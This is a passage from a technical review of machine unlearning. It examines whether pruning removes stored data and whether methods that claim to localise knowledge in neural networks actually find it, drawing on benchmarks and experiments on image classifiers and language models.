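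One exception is DiT, a large image generator (675 million weights) that produces images of a requested category. After ordinary pruning and fine-tuning, a classifier failed to recognise the unwanted category in only 4% of the generated images, so the model had forgotten almost nothing. PruneForget raised this to 100% with little loss of quality in other categories. But it changed both the score and the unlearning loss, so we can't tell which was responsible. When asked for the unwanted category, the model produced pure noise, which is what the unlearning loss encourages. No model was retrained for comparison because that would have taken too much computation.

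Choosing carefully which neurons to prune can still limit damage in image generators. *Forget-It-All* (2026) prunes neurons to remove several concepts at once. Pruning both the concept-specific neurons and the general ones, which serve no particular concept, removed the concepts but produced poor images. Keeping a small portion of the general neurons markedly improved the images without bringing the concepts back. This is better evidence that some neurons are needed for image quality than that others store the concepts.

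### Other methods under the same test

Tai and colleagues compared PruneForget with several other methods. The next table shows results on CIFAR-10 when half the data is to be forgotten and half the channels are removed. SFRon is an unlearning method that alternates between training on the retain set and gradient ascent on the forget set.

| Method | Forget error | Test accuracy | Average gap | Advantage on forget images |
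|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.60 | 92.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| SFRon, then pruning | 7.45 | 91.87 | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| Pruning, then SFRon | 12.99 | 88.79 | 3.19 | −1.78 |
| ℓ1 penalty, then pruning | 12.55 | 87.16 | 4.48 | 0.29 |
| LLM-Eraser | 18.05 | 81.61 | 11.68 | 0.34 |
| PruneForget | 7.44 | 92.22 | 0.06 | 0.34 |

Unlearning first and pruning afterwards does nearly as well as PruneForget, even though the pruning step doesn't take the forget set into account. With a tenth of the data to forget, the gaps were 0.07 and 0.01. Pruning first, as the sparsity view recommends, does much worse, because the unlearned network then makes more errors on the forget images than on the test images. But order isn't the only difference, since a network that unlearns first has 200 passes of pruning and fine-tuning in which to recover, and one that unlearns last has none.

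The large gaps for the ℓ1 penalty and LLM-Eraser mostly reflect general damage, since the two methods lose 5 and 11 points of test accuracy, respectively. Their advantage on the forget images is about as small as PruneForget's, so retained information about those images doesn't explain the gaps. LLM-Eraser, like PruneForget, uses the forget set to choose what to prune, so this guidance doesn't guarantee a good result. On Swin, LLM-Eraser did leave a clear trace of the forget images, with an advantage of 4.8 points on them.

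Tai and colleagues had to adapt both methods. The ℓ1 penalty originally acted on single weights in a network that kept its shape, but they used it to prepare the network for the removal of whole channels. LLM-Eraser was developed for language models, and they set its number of rounds so that its running time matched the other methods'. On Swin, they added a ten-pass phase to the ℓ1 method, and test accuracy ended at 44%, compared with 78% for the standard. This low accuracy may be due to unsuitable settings.

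### Can the mask remember deleted data?

In *The Right to be Forgotten in Pruning*, Xiao and colleagues argue that forget data has already influenced a pruning mask chosen before the deletion request, and that continuing to use such a mask could violate the right to be forgotten. Ordinary unlearning can't correct the mask, because it leaves the pruned weights at zero.

The paper concludes that pruning depends on the data, mainly from a comparison of two ResNet-18 networks at 60% sparsity. One was trained and pruned on all the data, and the other on the remaining 95% after 5% was deleted. Only about 58% of the pruned positions overlapped.

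An overlap of 58% means little unless we know how much to expect by chance. If two random masks each prune 60% of the weights, about 60% of the positions pruned by one will also be pruned by the other. If the 58% was measured this way, the two networks agreed no more than random masks would. But "overlap" could also mean the positions that both masks prune as a share of those that either prunes. For random masks, that share is 0.36/0.84, or 43%, so 58% would show some agreement.

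Either way, the comparison doesn't show that the deleted images caused the difference, because two training runs on the same data can also produce different masks. In *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?*, Grosse and Backes (2020) trained and iteratively pruned a network five times from each of five sets of starting weights, using the same data each time. When half the weights were pruned, masks from the same starting weights overlapped by about 50%, as random masks would. This was true of two small networks and of a small ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

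When Grosse and Backes fixed part of the randomness in training, the masks overlapped more than would be expected by chance. Some overlap appeared even between networks trained on different datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. The similarity of two masks therefore doesn't establish whether the networks were trained on similar data. *On Iterative Neural Network Pruning, Reinitialization, and the Similarity of Masks* (2020) also found different subnetworks of competitive accuracy within the same network, with the random seeds fixed.

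Xiao and colleagues say they changed only the training data. But deleting images also changes which of the remaining images appear together in each training step, even with the same random seed. A better test would train several networks on all the data and several on the retain set, then compare their masks. The deletion would have a detectable effect only if masks from the same dataset agreed more than masks from different datasets. To show that it matters which images are deleted, the test would also need runs with other images deleted.

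A mask can hold information about its training data. Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024) argue in *No Free Prune* that masks from iterative magnitude pruning share a lot of information with the dataset, because pruning selects them after the network has trained on all of it. The number of possible masks limits how much information a mask can hold. For ResNet-18 at 95% sparsity, this limit is about 3.2 million bits, while the labels of all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images need only about 166,000. The limit doesn't show how much of that capacity a real mask uses, or for which images, so it can't settle why iterative pruning failed to make unlearning easier.

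### Un-pruning

Xiao and colleagues' remedy is to let pruned weights return, so that a different set can go. "Un-pruning" starts from a sparse network and works as follows:

1. Give the pruned weights nonzero values again.
2. Apply any existing unlearning method to the full network.
3. Restore to the mask a fixed share of the pruned weights, choosing those that are now largest, and set the others back to zero.
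4. Repeat the first three steps several times.
5. Prune the smallest weights until the network returns to its original sparsity.

For example, a network at 60% sparsity that restores 5% of its weights in each of four rounds would reach 40% sparsity before the final pruning. Step 1 is necessary because most unlearning methods don't change weights that are zero. Resetting the pruned weights to their starting values worked better than giving them random ones.

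The standard for comparison is a network retrained and then pruned again on the retain set alone. Xiao and colleagues report that un-pruning brings the original mask closer to this network's mask, but they give few exact figures and no error bars. In one test on a vision transformer at 41% sparsity, the un-pruned mask overlapped 64% with the standard's. The overlap expected by chance is 59% if the figure counts kept weights and 41% if it counts pruned ones, and the paper's descriptions support both readings.

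They also adapt the error bound from the work on sparsity, and obtain

error = O(η² t ‖M ⊙ Θ‖ λ(M)),

which has the same form as before, except that the size of the surviving weights, ‖M ⊙ Θ‖, replaces the distance they moved, and the stretching factor λ(M) is never less than 1. The bound concerns how far the weights are from where they should be, not how many entries of the mask are wrong. The two can differ greatly, because magnitude pruning keeps or removes a weight according to a threshold. If many weights lie near the threshold, tiny changes in their values can alter a large part of the mask.

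Xiao and colleagues say that experiments support the bound, because the divergence between the weights of the un-pruned and standard networks increases with sparsity. But a sparser mask leaves fewer terms in ‖M ⊙ Θ‖, which should make the bound smaller. The divergence also increased with sparsity in the original network, before any un-pruning. At 40% sparsity it started at 19.06, and four of the six unlearning methods left it between 19.03 and 19.06. The other two, Fisher forgetting and certified unlearning, lowered it to about 16.5.

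The remaining evidence comes from attempts to reconstruct training images from the network's weights. Reconstructions from a 40%-sparse ResNet-18 were less accurate after un-pruning. In one test, they were about 9% further from the real images than before. This suggests that the network held less recoverable detail. It doesn't show that the lost detail was stored in the mask, because un-pruning also changes the surviving weights. Xiao and colleagues also don't report the result separately for deleted and retained images, or for the retrained network. Giving pruned weights new values and training again might make every image harder to reconstruct.

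To isolate the mask's effect, one could apply the original mask to one network and the standard's mask to another, give both the same starting weights, and train both on the retain set alone. The deleted images could then influence the first network only through its mask. If, over many runs, the first network still performed better on those images than the second, its mask must have carried information about them.

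Neither kind of test can find much when the forget set is a random tenth or half of CIFAR-10. There would be more to find if the forget set contained images with high memorization scores or deliberately wrong labels. If pruning guided by those images still did no better than pruning guided by similar images from the retain set, it would be much harder to argue that their influence is stored in separate weights.

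## Testing claims of location against known locations

Every localization method produces a list of weights or neurons, even when there is nothing to find. Comparing the lists from two methods can't show that either is correct, because both methods could be wrong in the same way. For example, any two methods that score neurons by their activity would miss the dormant backup neuron described earlier. Boglioni and colleagues call this kind of comparison circular, because it measures only how far two methods agree. A successful edit doesn't confirm a list either, since Wang and Veitch found that edits to randomly chosen attention heads often worked as well as edits to the selected ones. For a sound test, researchers have to fix where the information will be stored before the network learns anything, and then check whether a method finds that place.

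### Writing a sentence into chosen neurons

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, took 156 sentences defining things that became widely known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. Their language models had trained only on text released before that year. For each sentence, they picked a random 1% of a model's value vectors, the outgoing weights of its feed-forward neurons. They trained only these vectors until the model could recite the sentence, and then asked five localization methods to find the neurons:

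- **Activations**, which Lee and colleagues also tested, scores neurons by their activity.
- **Zero-Out** deletes each neuron on its own and measures how much worse the model recites the sentence.
- **Integrated gradients** raises the activations gradually from zero to their real values and adds up the gradients along the way.
- **Slimming** and **Hard Concrete**, both adapted from pruning, train a mask that keeps the sentence intact with as few neurons as possible. Hard Concrete also pushes each mask value towards 0 or 1.

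Chang and colleagues' second test used passages the models had memorised in ordinary training. Given 32 tokens of such a passage, a model could supply the next 48 almost perfectly. Nobody knows where these memories are stored, so the researchers deleted the neurons that a method selected for one passage and measured how much accuracy fell on that passage and on the other memorised passages.

The table shows both tests for Pythia-2.8B. The first two columns give the percentage of each method's selected neurons that were correct. Each method selected as many neurons as the sentence had been written into. The last two columns give the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, after deleting 0.5% of the neurons in nearly every layer.

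| Method | Found, 1% of neurons used | Found, 0.1% used | Loss on target passage | Loss on other passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 34.3 | 48.5 | 53.2 | 10.5 |
| Slimming | 37.0 | 48.3 | 45.1 | 7.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.6 | 18.0 | 30.3 | 2.1 |
| Zero-Out | 10.6 | 16.5 | 25.9 | 2.5 |
| Activations | 7.8 | 21.6 | 25.5 | 6.1 |
| Random | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

All five methods do far better than chance, but even the best miss about half the neurons or more. A perfect score may be impossible, because some of the randomly picked neurons will hardly respond to the sentence. Training then barely changes their value vectors, leaving little for a method to detect.

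The two pruning methods find about three times as many of the right neurons as Zero-Out does. Chang and colleagues think this is because the pruning methods train the whole mask at once, while the other methods consider one neuron at a time. Zero-Out's poor result supports this. It measures the exact damage from each deletion but still predicts badly which neurons matter when many are deleted together, as would be expected if the neurons interact functionally.

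On passages learned in the ordinary way, the pruning methods erase the most but also do the most damage to other passages, especially related ones. Deleting the neurons selected for one postal address also damaged the model's memory of other addresses, and there was similar interference among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. The methods may be imprecise, or the model may use the same neurons for related passages. Chang and colleagues can't tell which, because the true locations are unknown.

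They also found that deleting about 300 neurons spread over the layers of GPT-2 XL erased a passage much better than deleting the same number in one layer. The bottom layer was an exception, but deleting neurons there damaged every passage. So these memories appear to be spread across layers and partly shared, whereas the injected sentences were spread out by design.

### Personal data in scattered weights

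Chang and colleagues trained on one sentence at a time, without any ordinary text to keep the rest of the model stable, and didn't test unlearning. Boglioni and colleagues built LACUNA to do both, with a known location for every weight involved:

1. They took 1,200 invented people, with details such as e-mail addresses and phone numbers, and divided them into six groups.
2. They gave each group its own random 5% of the weights, with no overlap. The token table, the normalisation steps and the last two blocks were left out.
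3. They continued training two OLMo models, with one and seven billion weights, on 4.3 billion tokens of ordinary text and 3.4 billion about the invented people. Ordinary text could change every weight. Text about a person could change only that group's weights, thanks to gradient masking of the kind used in SGTM.
4. They made three groups the forget set and the other three the retain set.

About 15% of the maskable weights learned the forget data, and a different 15% learned the retain data. The tests cover four kinds of detail: e-mail address, phone number, birth city and driver's licence. For each kind, Boglioni and colleagues chose 100 people to forget and 100 to retain from those whose details the model had memorised.

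They then tried three existing unlearning methods. SimNPO is a variant of NPO that doesn't need the original model for comparison. AlphaEdit rewrites certain feed-forward layers while trying to leave other facts unchanged, and MemFlex is the gradient-based localization method described earlier. A fourth method, OracleGrad, is given the true forget mask and changes only the weights inside the mask, using gradient ascent on the forget set and ordinary training on the retain set.

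Boglioni and colleagues measured precision by scoring every weight on how much unlearning changed it. They then calculated the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen weight inside the forget masks has a higher score than a randomly chosen one outside, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 means perfect targeting, and 0.5 means none. They tried several scores, based on the size of the change, whether it reversed what the injection had done, and how it compared with the same method's changes to a model trained without masks. They reported whichever score gave the highest AUC, which tends to overstate precision.

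These are the results for e-mail addresses in the smaller model. The forget and retain columns show the percentage of tokens in the correct answer that the model still predicts. The MMLU column shows the change, in percentage points, on the general knowledge test mentioned earlier.

| Method | Forget | Retain | MMLU | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2 | 58.8 | +0.1 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8 | 98.0 | −1.5 | 0.500 |
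| SimNPO | 17.7 | 100.0 | −1.8 | 0.515 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.2 | 0.915 |

SimNPO removes most of the answers it should forget and keeps all the answers it should retain, yet its changes fall almost evenly on the right and wrong weights. The other three kinds of detail and the larger model gave nearly the same AUCs, between 0.512 and 0.516 for SimNPO. In the larger model, SimNPO lowered MMLU scores by 25 to 31 points, while OracleGrad changed them by less than two points.

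The scores in the retain column can miss unintended forgetting, because the forget and retain questions were always about different kinds of detail. A model that had stopped giving out anybody's e-mail address could still score 100%. The questions were designed this way because some methods failed when both sets were about the same kind of detail.

### What the two AUCs measure

SimNPO's small advantage over chance probably has nothing to do with the forget set in particular. Boglioni and colleagues also calculated the AUC with both the forget and retain masks counted as correct, which gave 0.519 for e-mail addresses. Suppose SimNPO changed the forget and retain weights equally, and both slightly more than the rest. The retain weights make up about 15 of every 85 outside the forget masks, and against them the method would have no advantage. The AUC for the forget masks alone should then be

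0.5 + 0.019 × 70/85 ≈ 0.516,

and the reported figure is 0.515. The same calculation comes within about 0.002 of the reported figure for all four kinds of detail in both models. SimNPO seems to have a slight preference for weights that learned personal data, and none for those that learned the data it was supposed to remove.

OracleGrad, by contrast, can't change any weight outside the forget masks, so its high AUC shows only that it worked as designed. If it changed a share p of the weights inside the masks and left the rest unchanged, ranking weights by the size of their change would give an AUC of p + (1 − p)/2. An AUC of 0.915 would then mean that it changed about 83% of the weights inside the masks.

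After further training on other people's data, OracleGrad's forgetting generally lasted better than that of the other methods, which suggests that changing the right weights removes information rather than hiding it. The exceptions were in numerical details, where SimNPO held up as well as OracleGrad, and MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the larger model.

Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of location, because OracleGrad also differs from the other methods in how it trains. It lacks a control that applies OracleGrad's training to a random set of weights of the same size. Lee and colleagues included such a control in their experiment on localized unlearning, and the wrong region did about as well as the right one.

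### Why LACUNA can't score the removal of neurons

Boglioni and colleagues didn't test any pruning method. To see how one would score, count each weight simply as pruned or not. If a method prunes a share a of the weights inside the forget masks and a share b of those outside, its AUC is

½ + (a − b)/2.

Removing whole neurons makes a and b almost equal, because the masks select individual weights at random. A neuron of the size used in GPT-2 small has 1,536 incoming and outgoing weights. About 15% of these, or 230, would be in the forget masks, with a standard deviation of only 14 across neurons. Even using the true masks to remove the 1% of neurons with the most forget weights would give an AUC of only about 0.501. A low score would therefore not be evidence that structured pruning fails to remove the intended information.

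Unstructured pruning could reach an AUC of 1 by zeroing exactly the weights in the forget masks, but this would be a terrible way to forget. Those weights were already part of a trained language model before the injection taught it about the invented people. If the injection moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.52, undoing it means subtracting 0.02, whereas pruning subtracts 0.52. The masks cover a random 15% of the maskable weights, and zeroing them all would damage everything the model knows, so the pruning mask with the best AUC could be among the most harmful.

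A fairer test of neuron removal would confine the data about each group of people to whole neurons and attention heads. Boglioni and colleagues trained some models this way in preliminary work, and these memorised the data about as well as models that used scattered weights. They chose scattered weights for the main experiments because that design makes no assumptions about the architecture. If the data were confined to whole neurons, there would be specific neurons for a pruner to find, but zeroing them would still remove whatever else they did.

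### Does ordinary storage look like this?

In LACUNA's models, each group's personal data is stored in weights scattered through nearly the whole network, and no other group's data can change those weights. The storage is therefore spread out but hardly shared, although sceptics about localization often mention spread and sharing together. This design probably makes the forget and retain data easier to separate than ordinary training would.

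The models also memorised fewer details about the invented people with the masks than when Boglioni and colleagues let the text about those people change every weight. When they shrank the masks to 1% or 2% of the weights, the models memorised too little to be useful. Ordinary training evidently uses more weights when it can. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that memory may not be very localised in dense models.

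Tests with a known location are therefore less realistic. Experiments on knowledge that models acquired through ordinary training avoid this problem, but researchers have to infer where the knowledge is stored, which brings back some of the circularity.

### Vectors that stand for concepts

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, looked for single value vectors that encode a recognisable concept. Multiplying a value vector by the model's output table scores every token in the vocabulary, showing which ones the vector makes more likely. For one vector in layer 20 of a Llama 2 model, the highest-scoring tokens include "Harry", "Hog", "Vol", "Herm" and "wand".

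The ConceptVectors benchmark consists of 285 value vectors from two models, each of which has 352,256. The researchers used a simple score to discard 30% of the vectors, had GPT-4 rate how clearly each remaining vector's top tokens expressed a concept, and picked the best by hand. They then added random noise to each chosen vector and kept it only if the model's answers changed for questions about that concept but stayed similar for other questions.

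The noise test makes the benchmark less circular, since it doesn't rely on the token lists alone. But it also selects the concepts most favourable to localization. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark leaves out concepts for which no such vector exists, so its results can't show how common this kind of storage is.

They tried to unlearn each concept in several ways. MEMIT is an editing method related to ROME that changes several layers. The version used here makes the model's predictions about the fact as uncertain as possible. "Ablation" adds noise to the concept vector and then runs gradient ascent on that vector alone. The table gives the results for the Llama model. Cosine similarity is 1 if the vector still points in the same direction, and token overlap is 1 if its top 200 tokens are the same. The last two columns compare the model's answers with its original ones, where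 1 means identical wording.

| Method | Cosine similarity | Token overlap | Answers about the concept | Answers about other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| DPO | 0.999 | 0.983 | 0.179 | 0.263 |
| NPO | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.186 | 0.262 |
| MEMIT | 0.964 | 0.813 | 0.036 | 0.349 |
| Ablation | 0.179 | 0.022 | 0.462 | 0.534 |

The first three methods greatly change what the model says about the concept but barely change the concept vector. Hong and colleagues conclude that these methods suppress knowledge without erasing it. The neurons' activity supports this, since the average activation of a concept's neuron on questions about that concept fell from 2.50 to 2.14 after gradient difference and to 1.42 after DPO. In the sum m₁v₁ + m₂v₂, training had reduced m and left v almost unchanged. Two prompts designed to get around unlearning raised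 the activation again, to about 3.1 after gradient difference and 2.1 after DPO, though they raised it by a similar amount in the original model.

The ablation result is weaker evidence. Hong and colleagues say that ablation removes knowledge of the concept, but answers about other concepts changed almost as much as answers about the target. The size of the noise may explain why. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each of a vector's 4,096 entries moves the vector by about 6.4, which matches the reported distance of 6.43. The cosine similarity of 0.18 between the original and noised vectors implies that the original was only about 1.2 long. The noise was so large that it was more than five times as long as the vector it was meant to erase, and in the other model, OLMo, it was dozens of times as long.

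The damaged vector adds a large random signal to the model's internal representation whenever the neuron is active. This could ruin an answer even if the model stored most of the relevant knowledge elsewhere. Damaging a randomly chosen concept vector hardly changed the answers, but that is a poor control because the neuron for an unrelated concept would rarely be active on these questions. Pruning the neuron would be a cleaner test because it sets the vector to zero without adding noise.

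### Where a model looks up a fact

Guo, Syed and colleagues suggest in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) that localization often fails because it finds the wrong stage of factual recall. When a language model completes "LeBron James plays the sport of", early feed-forward layers add information about the athlete to the internal representation, and later components extract the sport and turn it into an answer. Methods such as causal tracing look for components with a large effect on the output. Guo and colleagues call this output tracing and argue that it tends to find the components that extract facts rather than those that supply them.

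To find the layers that supply the facts, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from the model's internal representation at each layer. Accuracy rose quickly between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma-7B, and between layers 2 and 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They designated the feed-forward blocks in these layers as the lookup location. This approach wouldn't work for a second dataset of more varied facts, so there they traced which blocks fed the extraction components.

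In one test, researchers trained models to forget which athletes play basketball while keeping other facts. They let each localization method update about the same number of weights, except for two baselines, one that updated all feed-forward blocks and one that updated the whole model. The figures are accuracy in percent. The multiple-choice test asks about the forgotten athletes in a format that the unlearning didn't use.

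| Weights updated | Forget | Retain | Forget, multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2 | 99.5 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 99.8 | 84.9 | 61.1 |
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 100.0 | 76.7 | 60.2 |
| Random components | 95.2 | 98.0 | 82.2 | 61.2 |
| All feed-forward blocks | 0.0 | 99.4 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 98.5 | 19.6 | 59.5 |

When attribution patching, a faster approximation of causal tracing, is used to choose which parts of the model to update, the forgetting appears perfect in the original format. In the multiple-choice format, the model still gives the right sport for three quarters of the athletes, so it can still access most of the knowledge in another way. Updating the lookup layers instead avoids this problem.

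But the lookup layers' advantage over updating everything is doubtful. With four sports to choose from, a model with no information about these athletes would be right about 25% of the time by chance. Scores of 11.0% and 19.6% are below that, which suggests that the models had learned not to answer "basketball". Updating all feed-forward blocks gives the result closest to chance.

Editing the lookup layers had a clearer advantage when the test replaced the sports of 16 or 64 individual athletes. It produced the new answer in multiple-choice form over 40 percentage points more often than editing the other locations. After lookup editing, retraining on half the athletes brought back about 20% of the forgotten answers for the other half, compared with up to 63% after causal tracing, though the unlocalized and random baselines were competitive on this measure. Classifiers could still read the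 original sport from the early layers almost perfectly after output tracing, and least well after lookup editing. This is partly inevitable, because changes to late layers can't affect what earlier layers produce.

### What happened when the same locations were pruned

Guo and colleagues also compared the locations by pruning. They froze the weights, trained a mask that set some of them to zero, and compared masks that pruned the same number of weights. For the basketball athletes, masks based on output tracing reduced accuracy to zero in the original format with fewer weights pruned, but only pruning in the lookup layers carried over to multiple choice. On the varied facts, pruning in the lookup layers also worked better in the multiple-choice test, but the results did not differ significantly on reworded versions of the facts.

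When the mask could prune anywhere in the model, it zeroed 1.3% of the weights in the attention heads that extract facts, about 13 times the share it zeroed in the lookup layers (0.10%). A mask trained only to change the answers apparently tends to cut the route between the knowledge and the output. This is direct evidence that pruning can succeed without showing where a model stores its knowledge, even when training chooses all the pruned weights together.

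### What this means for the negative result

These experiments conflict less with Lee and colleagues' negative result than they seem to. Lee and colleagues picked value vectors at random for both the right and the wrong region, so both would have included neurons from the lookup layers. They compared neurons with similar neurons, while Guo and colleagues compared early layers with later ones. The layer could easily matter even if the choice of neurons within it doesn't.

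SimNPO's result in LACUNA supports Lee and colleagues, because it again shows that a model can stop giving the forget answers without much change to the weights that learned them. OracleGrad's more durable forgetting is evidence against their view, but the two studies measured different things. Lee and colleagues judged their models mainly by their output right after unlearning, when cancelling a piece of knowledge can look the same as erasing it. Running OracleGrad with wrong masks and then giving those models the same further training would show whether the durability comes from the location or the method.

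## Whether a pruned skill returns

Right after pruning, knowledge that was deleted can look the same as knowledge that was only cut off from the output. If it was deleted, the network should need as much training to regain it as a network that never had it, whereas a little training should reconnect knowledge that was only cut off. In the earlier example of a neuron s that switches on the programming knowledge k, deleting either one ruins performance on code, but if only s is deleted, training would have just one neuron to rebuild.

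Relearning speed measures this difference. Suppose a pruned network regains a certain accuracy on the forget set after 40 training steps, and the retrained model reaches the same accuracy after 400. The pruned network needed a tenth of the training, so it must have kept something useful. The comparison with the retrained model is necessary because some material is easy for any network to learn.

### Half the neurons removed

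The best-known experiment on pruning and relearning lacks this comparison. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) fine-tuned small language models to mark the names of people, places and organisations in news text, then tried to prune away the concept of location.

Lo and colleagues scored each neuron by the absolute difference between its average activation on words labelled as locations and its average on all other words. They set the weights of the highest-scoring half of the neurons to zero and retrained the model on the original task. The neuron numbers they report imply 768 units per layer, which matches the number of channels in the main pathway rather than the number of feed-forward neurons, so the units may be partly arbitrary.

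The next table shows the F1 score for all kinds of names. F1 combines precision, the share of marked names that are correct, with recall, the share of real names that the model marks. DistilBERT and DistilGPT2 are compressed versions of two early language models.

| Model | Neurons pruned | Before | After pruning | After 2 passes | After 8 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | Top half for locations | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
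| DistilBERT | Top half for people's names | 0.938 | 0.037 | 0.905 | 0.921 |
| DistilGPT2 | Top half for locations | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2 | Random half | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

After pruning, DistilBERT lost nearly all its ability, then recovered most of it in two passes over the training data. Lo and colleagues conclude that the pruned concept moved to earlier layers and to neurons that were "primed" for it because they already responded to similar words. For example, the words that most strongly activated one neuron at first included "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two passes, they included "Egyptian", "Palestinian", "Maltese" and "Damascus".

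The evidence that the concept moved to earlier layers is weaker than it looks. The last layer's share of DistilBERT's high-scoring neurons fell from 22% to 9%, while layer 4's rose from 14% to 20%. But pruning had removed most of the last layer's neurons, which left less room for the concept there. The scores are also ranks, so removing the top half of the neurons raises the others' scores even if their activity stays the same. After the test with people's names, the last layer still had the highest average score. For DistilGPT2 before any pruning, one of the paper's tables puts 26% of the high-scoring neurons in the last layer and another puts 7% there, perhaps because somebody swapped the columns.

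The evidence for priming is also mixed. Lo and colleagues compared each neuron's top words before and after, scoring their similarity up to a maximum of 1. In DistilBERT, neurons that responded strongly to locations after retraining tended to have responded to similar words before. In DistilGPT2, similarity was high for most neurons, whether or not they had taken up the concept. When the concept was people's names, the last two layers responded to it most strongly, but their average similarity was only 0.11 and 0.04. Lo and colleagues warn against assuming a definite link.

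### Did the pruned neurons hold the concept?

In the table's two DistilGPT2 rows, pruning random neurons did over four times as much damage as pruning the neurons ranked highest for locations. If the ranked neurons held the concept, removing them should have done more damage. Lo and colleagues say they expected this result because random neurons probably don't capture coherent concepts that the task needs, but that would be a reason to expect less damage from removing random neurons.

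They ran the random control only on DistilGPT2, so DistilBERT might collapse after losing any half of its neurons. The collapse was certainly not specific to locations. Locations are about 30% of the names in the data, so a model that lost only locations would still mark about two thirds of all names, but DistilBERT's recall fell from 0.94 to 0.15. Pruning the neurons for people's names caused almost the same collapse.

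The recovery is also hard to interpret because the model was retrained on its original training data. That data has 7,140 labelled locations, so in two passes the model was trained on more than 14,000 examples of the concept it was supposed to have lost. The original fine-tuning had taken only three passes. DistilGPT2 ended well above its starting score, which a surviving copy of the old skill could not explain, so it must have learned something new in the extra passes.

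Separating relearning from fresh learning would take two changes to the experiment. Retraining the pruned model on text that mentions no locations would show whether the concept returns without being taught. Researchers could also take a second model that had never learned the concept, prune the same neurons, and retrain both models on the same text about locations. If the first model learned faster, the difference would come from what survived pruning. An ordinary pretrained model could not serve as the second model, because all such models are trained on text about places. Researchers could instead train a small model on filtered text or test a concept invented for the experiment.

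### The loss just after pruning

The drop right after pruning may also be a poor guide to what a network can regain. Many pruning methods, going back to Le Cun and colleagues, aim to remove the weights whose deletion raises the loss least. In *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?*, Feng, Tao and Wang (2026) tested whether a low loss after pruning leads to good performance after retraining. They trained about 37,000 models, most of them small, and compared many pruning masks for the same network.

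They used Kendall's correlation, which compares every pair of masks to measure how often the ranking by loss after pruning agrees with the ranking by final accuracy. If a lower loss always led to a higher accuracy, the correlation would be −1. In a tiny digit-recognition network that lost a fifth of the filters in one layer, it was between −0.60 and −0.76, so the loss was a useful guide to final accuracy. This failed to hold in networks of ordinary size that lost half the filters in their pruned layers. The correlation was 0.02 for ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, 0.01 for VGG-19 on CIFAR-100 and 0.19 for ResNet-18 on ImageNet. With VGG-19, 71% of the random masks had a higher final accuracy than the mask with the lowest loss after pruning.

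The loss immediately after pruning may be a poor predictor of final accuracy partly because random masks of the same size lead to similar results. Ten such masks for a vision transformer gave final accuracies between 74.1% and 76.3%, a narrow range in which to predict differences. Still, Feng and colleagues found that accuracy after only a tenth of the retraining was strongly correlated with final accuracy, so a short period of retraining is a much better guide than the immediate loss.

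These models were retrained on all their data and were not meant to forget anything, so the result applies to unlearning only by analogy. It still suggests caution about experiments like Pochinkov and Schoots's, which measured only the immediate drop in performance. Feng and colleagues note that choosing weights by their immediate effect still works well when no retraining follows.

### Forgotten images that return without being shown

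Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) ran a much cleaner test of leftover information in *From Dormant to Deleted*. They trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and made it forget 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes, chosen because a network that has never seen them often gets them wrong. A model retrained without them recognised slightly less than half. When the pictures were typical or randomly chosen aeroplanes, the retrained model was nearly perfect, so those pictures can't reveal what another network retains.

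After unlearning, Siddiqui and colleagues trained each network for ten more passes on the retain set alone. Three of the methods, including SCRUB, had lowered accuracy on the forgotten aeroplane pictures to around 50%. The extra training raised it to nearly 100%, although it included none of those pictures. Accuracy on them did not change in the model that had been retrained from scratch without them.

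This result is hard to explain unless the information was still in the weights. The retain set can't have supplied it, because the retrained model was trained only on that set and still failed on half the pictures. This rules out fresh learning, which remains a possible explanation for Lo and colleagues' models. A simple membership-inference test failed to detect the problem, with an accuracy of 51.6% for SCRUB and 52.2% for the retrained model, where guessing would give 50%.

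Siddiqui and colleagues also found that training on retained images from the original training set restored more of the lost accuracy than training on test images. Perhaps the retained images pull the weights back towards the original solution, which also fit the forgotten images.

### Distance from the original weights

Siddiqui and colleagues then looked for properties of the weights that predict whether forgetting lasts. One is the straight-line distance between the original and unlearned weights. SCRUB and the other methods whose forgetting reversed easily had moved the weights only a little, while more durable methods had moved them further.

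The other property depends on the networks in between. Mixing the two sets of weights in proportion,

(1 − a) × original + a × unlearned,

gives a series of networks as a goes from 0 to 1. For SCRUB, accuracy stays high all the way. Between the original and the retrained model it collapses in the middle, even though both started from the same initial weights. A collapse suggests that the unlearned network has found a different solution, but it predicted durability less well than distance did. One method created a collapse without moving the weights far, and its forgetting was less durable on CIFAR-10.

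They used this to develop new unlearning methods. The simplest adds random noise to every weight and then fine-tunes on the retain set. The table compares it with fine-tuning under weight decay, which steadily shrinks all the weights. Forget accuracy is measured on unusual aeroplanes, and all accuracies are percentages.

| Method | Passes of unlearning | Forget accuracy after unlearning | After more training on retain set | Final test accuracy |
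|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.7 |
| Weight decay | 30 | 77.8 | 93.6 | 93.2 |
| Weight decay | 100 | 41.8 | 66.1 | 92.8 |
| Noise | 1 | 43.5 | 61.1 | 90.1 |
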